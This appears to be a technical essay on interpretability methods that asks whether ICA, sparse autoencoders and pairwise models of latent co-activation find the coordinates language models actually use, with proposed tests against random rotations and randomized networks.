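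Word vectors ignore context, so results about them may not hold for a language model's activations. Random projections gave evidence of dependence in images, but they don't here. Liu and Han found that random projections of language model activations are close to Gaussian after each activation is divided by its length. The ICA components could still be dependent. Suppose that 768 coordinates form 384 pairs, that the two members of each pair always lie on a circle, and that the pairs are independent of one another. A random projection adds up hundreds of independent contributions, so it is nearly Gaussian, even though each coordinate determines its partner up to sign. Dividing by length also removes shared variation in size, which was important in the images. A shuffling test for activations therefore needs to examine pairs and small groups of coordinates, because projections of the whole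 activation can miss this kind of dependence.

### A circle has no best axes

For points spread evenly around a circle, as in the earlier example, every rotation leaves the same dependence, so minimizing it can't select any axes. If θ is equally likely to be any angle, we can write the coordinates as

x = √2 cos θ, y = √2 sin θ

Because x² + y² is always 2, one square falls by as much as the other rises. Their correlation is therefore −1, and their average product is 0.5.

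Even so, the dependence is easy to miss. If we record only the sign of each coordinate, the four combinations are equally likely and the total correlation is zero, whichever axes we choose.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months of the year too. If the seven days were evenly spaced and equally common, turning the circle by a seventh of a full turn would leave the data unchanged, so for any best pair of axes, six others would be equally good. In real text, one pair might come out slightly ahead, but that could simply be because people write about Fridays more often than Tuesdays.

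Engels and colleagues use the dependence that no rotation can remove to test for features with several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are independent or that never occur together. To measure independence, they try many rotations of a two-dimensional set of points and take the lowest mutual information between the coordinates. To test whether the parts never occur together, they look for the direction along which the most points lie close to a single value.

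Engels and colleagues applied the test to 1,000 clusters of SAE latents from GPT-2. The clusters for days, months and years, which they had already picked out by eye, ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. But few of the other high-scoring clusters were interpretable, and they say they do not know whether such features are rare, have more than two dimensions, or are missed by their method.

### A pairwise model of SAE latents

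*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied curved concepts other than circles in Llama 3.1 8B, including temperatures, colours and years. A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface. An SAE could represent one with a few latents whose directions span the space containing it. In practice, the SAEs spread each concept over many more latents than that space has dimensions, and each latent responded to only part of the concept. Among the latents for years, some fired on every year with a particular last digit, and others carried information about the decade.

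To find out which latents belong together, Bhalla and colleagues recorded each one as on (+1) or off (−1) and fitted a pairwise model. The bias hᵢ accounts for how often latent i fires. The coupling Jᵢⱼ describes how latents i and j depend on each other given the states of all the others. The model is too large to normalize exactly, so they fitted it using pseudo-likelihood, which measures how well the model predicts each latent from all the others. They then grouped latents with strong couplings of either sign and checked that the activity within each group had only a few dimensions.

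The signs of the couplings are supposed to reveal how the latents divide up the concept:

| Couplings within the group | How the latents represent the concept |
|---|---|
| Mostly positive | A few latents fire together for every value |
| Mostly negative | Each latent fires for its own range of values and rarely alongside the others |
| Mixed | Several overlapping latents fire for each range |

On artificial data with 48 known curves and surfaces, the couplings formed blocks that matched the true groups when the SAE allowed a moderate number of active latents. For Llama, Bhalla and colleagues used an SAE with 32,768 latents, with an average of 64 active per token. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group nobody had been looking for, which represents how uncertain or imprecise a scientific measurement is.

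The couplings also clearly separated nine latents, already known to represent colours, days and temperature, into those three concepts, but the similarity of the latents' directions did not. A much simpler measure, how often one latent fires given that another does, also worked, so fitting the pairwise model may not be necessary for finding groups.

### Do pairs suffice?

Bhalla and colleagues do not compare the pairwise model with one that includes third-order terms, and they do not report its likelihood on held-out data. Couplings that recover sensible groups are useful, but they do not show that pairwise terms are enough. In support of the pairwise model, the paper cites the success of such models in the retina and a theorem that two latents with zero coupling are independent given the states of the others. The theorem holds only if there are no higher-order interactions. In the noisy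 coins example, a pairwise model sets every coupling to zero, although any two of the variables predict the third correctly nine times in ten.

Curved concepts can require more than pairwise interactions, even in a simple case. Suppose three latents each fire on half of a circle, with the halves centred 120 degrees apart, so that one or two of them are on at every point. If we look only at tokens where the concept is present, a pairwise model with strong negative couplings reproduces this pattern exactly. If we look at all tokens, and the concept is present on 10% of them, a pairwise model can no longer reproduce it.

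| Tokens included | Total correlation in bits | Bits beyond pairs | All three on (data) | All three on (pairwise model) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 0.42 | 0 | never | never |
| All tokens | 0.13 | 0.05 | never | 1.0% |

With all tokens included, pairwise interactions account for only about 60% of the dependence, and the pairwise model predicts a combination that never occurs. The couplings also switch from negative to positive, mainly because the latents are all off whenever the concept is absent. An analyst who looked only at the signs would wrongly conclude that the three latents fire together.

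Testing for third-order terms across a whole SAE would be very difficult. Pérez-Reche points out that the data required grows exponentially with the order of the interaction. In the Llama SAE, an average latent fires on about 0.2% of tokens. If the latents were independent, an average pair would fire together about 1,900 times in 500 million tokens, and an average triple fewer than four times. There are also nearly 6 trillion triples to test. Pérez-Reche adds that anyone arguing for higher-order terms should show that these terms do more than improve the fit, since pairwise models can often fit equally well.

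*PolySAE* (2026) describes an SAE whose decoder includes products of two and three latents, and reports triples in which the third latent makes the meaning of a pair more specific. These products describe how latents combine to reconstruct an activation, so they don't show whether the latents fire together more often than their pairwise statistics would predict.

### Independent groups instead of independent coordinates

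Groups of coordinates may be independent even if single coordinates cannot be. Independent subspace analysis, an extension of ICA, allows dependence within groups that the analyst chooses in advance. Engels and colleagues propose a similar change to the superposition hypothesis, in which an activation is a sum of features that may each have several dimensions. On this view, the days of the week form one feature that occupies a plane, and it doesn't matter that the plane has no preferred axes. The block models in the description-length search apply the same principle to binary data.

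Bhalla and colleagues report some evidence for this view. When they compared different SAE designs, the latents' directions were only weakly similar. But on inputs from one curved concept, the designs represented positions along the curve in very similar ways. The curve therefore seems more stable than the latents that cover it, at least for concepts the researchers chose because they vary smoothly.

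It is hard to decide where a group ends. A single group containing every coordinate leaves no dependence between groups, so the criterion needs some penalty on group size. The word vectors suggest that natural boundaries may be hard to find. The component for acids depends strongly on the one for DNA, which depends strongly on the one for blood and organs, which depends strongly on the one for mental disorders. Grouping every pair with a strong dependence would put acids and mental disorders in the same feature, but cutting the chain anywhere would leave strong dependence between groups.

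Dependence alone also cannot distinguish one concept with several dimensions from several concepts that occur together. Monday and Tuesday are positions on a single circle, whereas food and beer are separate subjects that people often write about together. Bhalla and colleagues intend their couplings to separate these cases, but a pairwise model removes only the dependence that other latents explain. If food and beer are directly associated in the text, their latents will still be coupled. Checking that a group's activity has few dimensions helps, but two separate concepts also occupy only two dimensions.

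A more decisive test is practical for small groups of latents. Twenty latents have about a million on-or-off patterns, so each model's likelihood can be calculated exactly, and a third-order model has only 1,140 more terms than a pairwise one. Researchers could choose the groups using one set of documents, fit independent, pairwise and third-order models to a second set, and compare how many bits each model takes to encode a third set. They should also fit a model in which one hidden variable influences the whole group, since the image results suggest that it might beat the pairwise and third-order models with far fewer parameters. Random groups of equally common latents would show how much dependence to expect without a shared concept, and shuffled data would show whether the larger models gain anything by overfitting.

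To test whether the groups are independent of each other, researchers could combine two small groups and measure how many bits a joint model saves over two separate ones. For ICA, they could repeat the measurements in randomly rotated bases, using the components' actual values because thresholding can itself create higher-order dependence. If the ICA basis left nearly as much dependence as a random rotation, as it did for images, the criterion would give little reason to prefer its axes. The training and held-out data have to come from different documents, because tokens from the same passage are too closely related.

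## Whether the network uses the coordinates that the criterion selects

Even if a basis is unique and its coordinates are fully independent, the network might not use those coordinates to compute its output. Independence is a property of the activations on a set of inputs, and it doesn't depend on what later layers do with them. Suppose we record the activations at layer 6 of a trained network and then replace the weights of every later layer with random numbers. The output becomes nonsense, but the activations at layer 6 stay the same, so ICA, an SAE or a search by description length would return the same basis. No method that uses only one layer's activations can show whether later layers use the coordinates it finds.

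Supporters of the criterion can reply that training adjusts all the layers together, so early layers come to produce what later layers use. The statistics of layer 6 may therefore be a good clue to what layer 7 uses. This is plausible, but it needs evidence other than those statistics.

### Readable, predictive and selective coordinates

A coordinate is readable if a person or a language model can describe the inputs on which it is large. A good description shows that the coordinate follows a pattern in the text, but not whether the network uses that pattern. Descriptions based only on the inputs where the coordinate is largest can also overstate how readable it is. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports that interpretability scores fell considerably on randomly chosen text, although SAE latents still scored higher than the alternatives.

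Coordinates are predictive if a simple classifier, called a probe, can recognize a concept from only a few of them. If the probe succeeds, the activation concentrates information about the concept in those few coordinates. But researchers train the probe, and the network itself may contain nothing like it.

A coordinate is selective if changing it alters one aspect of the network's behaviour and leaves the rest alone. Selectivity is the most direct evidence that the network uses a coordinate, provided that researchers measure what the network does after the change. Any complete linear basis, even a random one, lets us change one coordinate and keep the others at that layer fixed, so being able to do this is not evidence of use. A large change can also produce an activation unlike any from real text, so the network's response may be misleading.

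### How ICA components perform

Liu and Han collected all three kinds of evidence on GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. The higher excess kurtosis of ICA directions was expected because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. SAE directions also had higher kurtosis than random ones, which is more informative because SAE training does not directly optimize for it.

High kurtosis may often indicate little more than a response to a particular word. Liu and Han measured how much of the preceding text each component needs to rank among the 15 strongest at a given token again. In all three models, components with higher kurtosis tended to need less text, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. One GPT-2 component that responds to the word "after" has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs only that word. Another, which responds to repeated section headers, has an excess kurtosis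 of 23 and needs nearly eight tokens.

To test readability, annotators labelled 50 randomly chosen components from each model. They were highly confident in 127 of the 150 labels. For each of those 127 components, a second annotator then wrote prompts that should activate it and similar prompts that should not. The results supported 121 labels fully and six partially. For example, a component labelled "gaming language" scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight in a video game but 0.2 on a similarly worded sentence about leaving before dinner.

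This is good evidence that the labels predict when the components are active. However, the project's own annotators did the labelling, the second annotator saw the original labels, and the sample included only components that had converged. The audit also gives no comparable figure for random directions or SAE latents.

In the probing test, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently better than PCA. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, it also beat Matryoshka SAEs restricted to smaller dictionaries. ICA's advantage over PCA gives the criterion some support, because both methods produce uncorrelated coordinates and the advantage probably comes from ICA's rotation towards non-Gaussian axes.

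Liu and Han also used targeted probe perturbation. They trained a probe for each of several classes, such as news topics, then set to zero the N coordinates most closely associated with one class. Ideally, only the probe for that class gets worse. ICA did better than public SAEs when N was small or medium, but at larger N, SAEs did as well and sometimes better. Liu and Han attribute this to dictionary size. They count the positive and negative sides of each ICA component separately, which gives GPT-2 Small at most 1,536 coordinates per layer. Setting 100 coordinates to zero removes about 7% of that basis, compared with 0.4% of an SAE with 24,576 latents.

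The perturbation results are the weakest part of the case for ICA. The test measures damage to probes that researchers trained, so it does not show whether the network's own output changes selectively. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) also advises against using the test's metric to evaluate SAEs. On artificial data with known features, the metric at its standard setting of N = 10 had a correlation of −0.03 with how well the SAEs' directions matched the true ones. On Gemma 2 2B, scores at N = 500 fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse.

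The scores were also noisy at the smaller values of N, where ICA has its advantage. When Chanin tested one SAE five times at N = 50, the scores averaged 0.094, and two single runs would have to differ by at least 0.083 for the difference to be reliable. Probing did better, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 on tasks that involved features the SAEs could have learned. Liu and Han acknowledge the problem and interpret the perturbation scores only alongside their other results.

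The overlap between ICA and SAE directions is moderate. In GPT-2, the component for "after" has a cosine similarity of 0.44 to its closest SAE direction, compared with about 0.15 expected for the best match among 30,000 random directions. The matching latent is also the most active one on the same token. At the low end, a component for water has a similarity of 0.10 to its closest latent, which is off when the component is strongest. This partial agreement suggests that both methods find some of the same structure in the activations. But since both favour directions that are occasionally very active, their agreement is little evidence that the network uses those directions.

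### Readable latents from random networks

If readable latents come from what a network has learned, an untrained network should not produce them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated them.

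The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, but the random versions of smaller models scored lower than the trained ones. In another control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared. Scores then fell nearly to chance, because the activations no longer depended on the words.

Heap and colleagues suggest that the sparse structure may already be in the text. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a matrix gives another sparse sum with the same activities. In further experiments, the outputs of a random two-layer network were fairly easy to encode sparsely even when its inputs were Gaussian. So a random network may both preserve sparse structure in its input and add more.

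ICA finds the same sources after any invertible linear map, so it cannot distinguish a trained linear layer from a random invertible one.

Heap and colleagues found that SAE latents from random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. They therefore do not conclude that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. Annotators described 54 of Liu and Han's sampled components as responding to particular words, which is weaker evidence of learning because a random network might also produce such components. Another 25 responded to things like genre, position or distant context, which are harder to explain without training. Liu and Han report no random-network control for ICA, although refitting ICA to a random network would take little compute.

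Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized part of the SAE instead of the language model. In one baseline, they fixed the latents' directions at random values. In another, they let the directions move but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In a third, they fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent fires. The baselines came close to fully trained SAEs on every measure:

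| Measure | Fully trained SAE | Partly random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Causal editing uses latents to change one fact in the model's predictions without changing related facts. The last row therefore shows that even a successful intervention on the network's output is weak evidence for a particular set of directions unless it does better than a random baseline. But the baselines are only partly random, because the rest of each SAE still trains, and 36% of a direction's squared length can come from training even if the direction keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point.

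### Interaction within a layer and between layers

Total correlation and interaction order measure how coordinates vary together within one layer. The network's computation depends on how coordinates in one layer affect those in the next, which can differ from how they vary together. Two independent coin flips, s₁ and s₂, have no statistical interaction, but if a later layer computes their product, the effect of each depends on the other. Conversely, two coordinates that always rise and fall together may feed separate neurons.

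Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tried to choose coordinates by their effects on the next layer. Their method starts with whitening, as ICA does, and removes directions with almost no variance. ICA then chooses a rotation from the distribution of the activations, while the Local Interaction Basis uses the Jacobian J, a matrix of how much each feature in the next layer changes when we slightly change each coordinate in this one.

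The method works backwards from the final layer. It computes J for every input, sums JᵀJ over all the inputs, and uses the eigenvectors of the sum as the new axes. It then drops directions that have almost no effect on the next layer and scales the others by the strength of their effect. If the eigenvalues all differ, the axes are unique up to sign, even for Gaussian activations. Bushnaq and colleagues hoped that these axes would also make the connections between layers sparse, but did not prove it.

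To measure sparsity, they removed as many connections between coordinates as they could without noticeably harming performance. They first tested transformers trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. The new basis needed fewer connections than PCA for all five random seeds across the attention layer, but for only three across the MLP, the block of neurons that follows attention.

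The results were clearer for small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. The new basis needed fewer connections in every layer and for every seed. It also isolated a single direction in each layer that separated animals from vehicles, whereas PCA spread this distinction over several. Setting the direction to its average value for each image's correct category raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that later layers use the direction, since changing it would otherwise have made no difference. It doesn't show that the network would normally classify better, because the intervention gives the network part of the answer.

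The method brought no substantial gain on language models. In GPT-2 Small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80 to 95% of the connections in either the new basis or the PCA basis before the loss rose by 0.1. The new basis did slightly better than PCA, but the results were noisy and the features were no easier to interpret. One feature's strongest examples were mostly the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card, but this pattern did not explain the examples with intermediate values. The researchers suspect that the method failed because language models have more features than dimensions, which no ordinary basis can represent.

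In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) use overcomplete dictionaries instead. They train one SAE on the input to an MLP and another on its output, and penalize the absolute values of the entries in the Jacobian between the two sets of latents. With 32 latents active on each side, the Jacobian has at most 1,024 nonzero entries for each token. The penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, and interpretability scores stayed about the same.

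Two pairs of dictionaries can be equally sparse and about equally readable but differ greatly in how sparsely their latents affect one another across layers. Making activations sparse therefore does not by itself find the simplest description of the computation.

The paper also partly answers the random-transformer result, which came from an overlapping group of researchers. The Jacobians were much sparser for trained models than for copies with random weights, and the penalty helped more on the trained models. With ordinary SAEs, the trained models' Jacobians were only slightly sparser. Connections between layers can therefore reveal learned structure that interpretability scores miss, but ordinary SAEs capture only some of it. The method covers one MLP at a time, and it does not show that its latents are the only ones with sparse connections.

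### Changing one feature at a time

An intervention can also spill over because features share directions. If two features have directions of length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3, raising one by 10 also raises the amount of activation along the other's direction by 3. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, prove an upper bound on the resulting error in a simplified linear model. For an intervention of size δ on one of d features, the part of the bound that depends on the intervention is proportional to

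δ² (d − 1) μ

where μ is the average squared cosine similarity between different features. Directions that are closer to perpendicular therefore give a better guarantee.

Superposition limits how far this can go. Miller and colleagues cite a general bound on overlapping directions, which implies that (d − 1)μ is at least d/m − 1 for d features in m dimensions. For 65,536 features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, this lower bound is about 27. Any two features may overlap only slightly, with a typical cosine of about 0.02, but the total overlap across all features is not small. In practice, most of this overlap does not affect an SAE, because it keeps only a few latents active.

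Miller and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning an SAE with a penalty on overlapping directions and inserting it in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. They then held the dictionary fixed and fine-tuned the language model around it on math problems. In each test, they replaced the latent for one male first name with the latent for another while the model solved a word problem. They tried every ordered pair of 12 names on 30 problems, or 3,960 cases in total.

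With the strongest penalty, the new name appeared in the solution 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. Mathematical accuracy was about the same. The evidence that the penalty reduces spillover is weaker. The share of the original solution that survived the swap, measured by the longest matching sequence of tokens, rose only from 0.763 without a penalty to 0.773 with the strongest one. With the two weaker penalties it was 0.746 and 0.730, lower than with no penalty.

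This experiment is more direct than targeted probe perturbation because it measures the network's own output. But the network was trained to work with the dictionary, so the experiment shows that a network can learn to use coordinates someone else has chosen, not that the original network already used them. Changing the names in a word problem also doesn't change the correct answer, so the test does not show whether a change to a feature would propagate through a calculation. The experiment doesn't test independence either, because the penalty applies to the angles between directions, which ICA leaves almost unrestricted.

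### A test that could count for or against a basis

The experiments so far do not compare the ICA basis with other bases in which the activations have the same variances and correlations. Researchers could whiten the activations, apply several hundred random rotations and test each resulting basis against ICA. Any consistent advantage for ICA would then have to come from its choice of axes.

Researchers could measure the effects on neurons in the next MLP, whose axes are already privileged, so nobody has to choose a second basis. The test that needs the least compute is to rewrite each neuron's incoming weights in the new coordinates and count how many coordinates the neuron mainly draws on. For a stronger test, they could change one coordinate by an amount that occurs in real text, run the rest of the network, and record how many neurons respond and how the output changes. They should choose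 the coordinates and predict the effects in advance. Some of those effects should alter the answer, for example by changing a quantity in a word problem instead of a name.

Randomizing the weights in all the later layers leaves the ICA basis unchanged, so repeating the test with those weights would show whether any advantage depends on learned computation. If ICA beat nearly all the random rotations in the trained network but not in the randomized one, that would be strong evidence that the trained network favours the ICA axes. If ICA kept its advantage in the randomized network, the advantage would more likely come from the statistics of the activations.

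If ICA did no better than a typical rotation in the trained network, that would be evidence against the ICA basis, provided the test could detect a direction known to matter, such as the one for animals and vehicles. The network could still have privileged directions, because a layer with more features than dimensions might have more of them than any one basis can contain. For SAEs, the partly random dictionaries of Korznikov and colleagues would be a fairer comparison than random rotations. If ICA did better than random rotations but worse than a basis chosen from Jacobians, statistical independence would be a useful clue to the network's coordinates, but not the best way to choose them.
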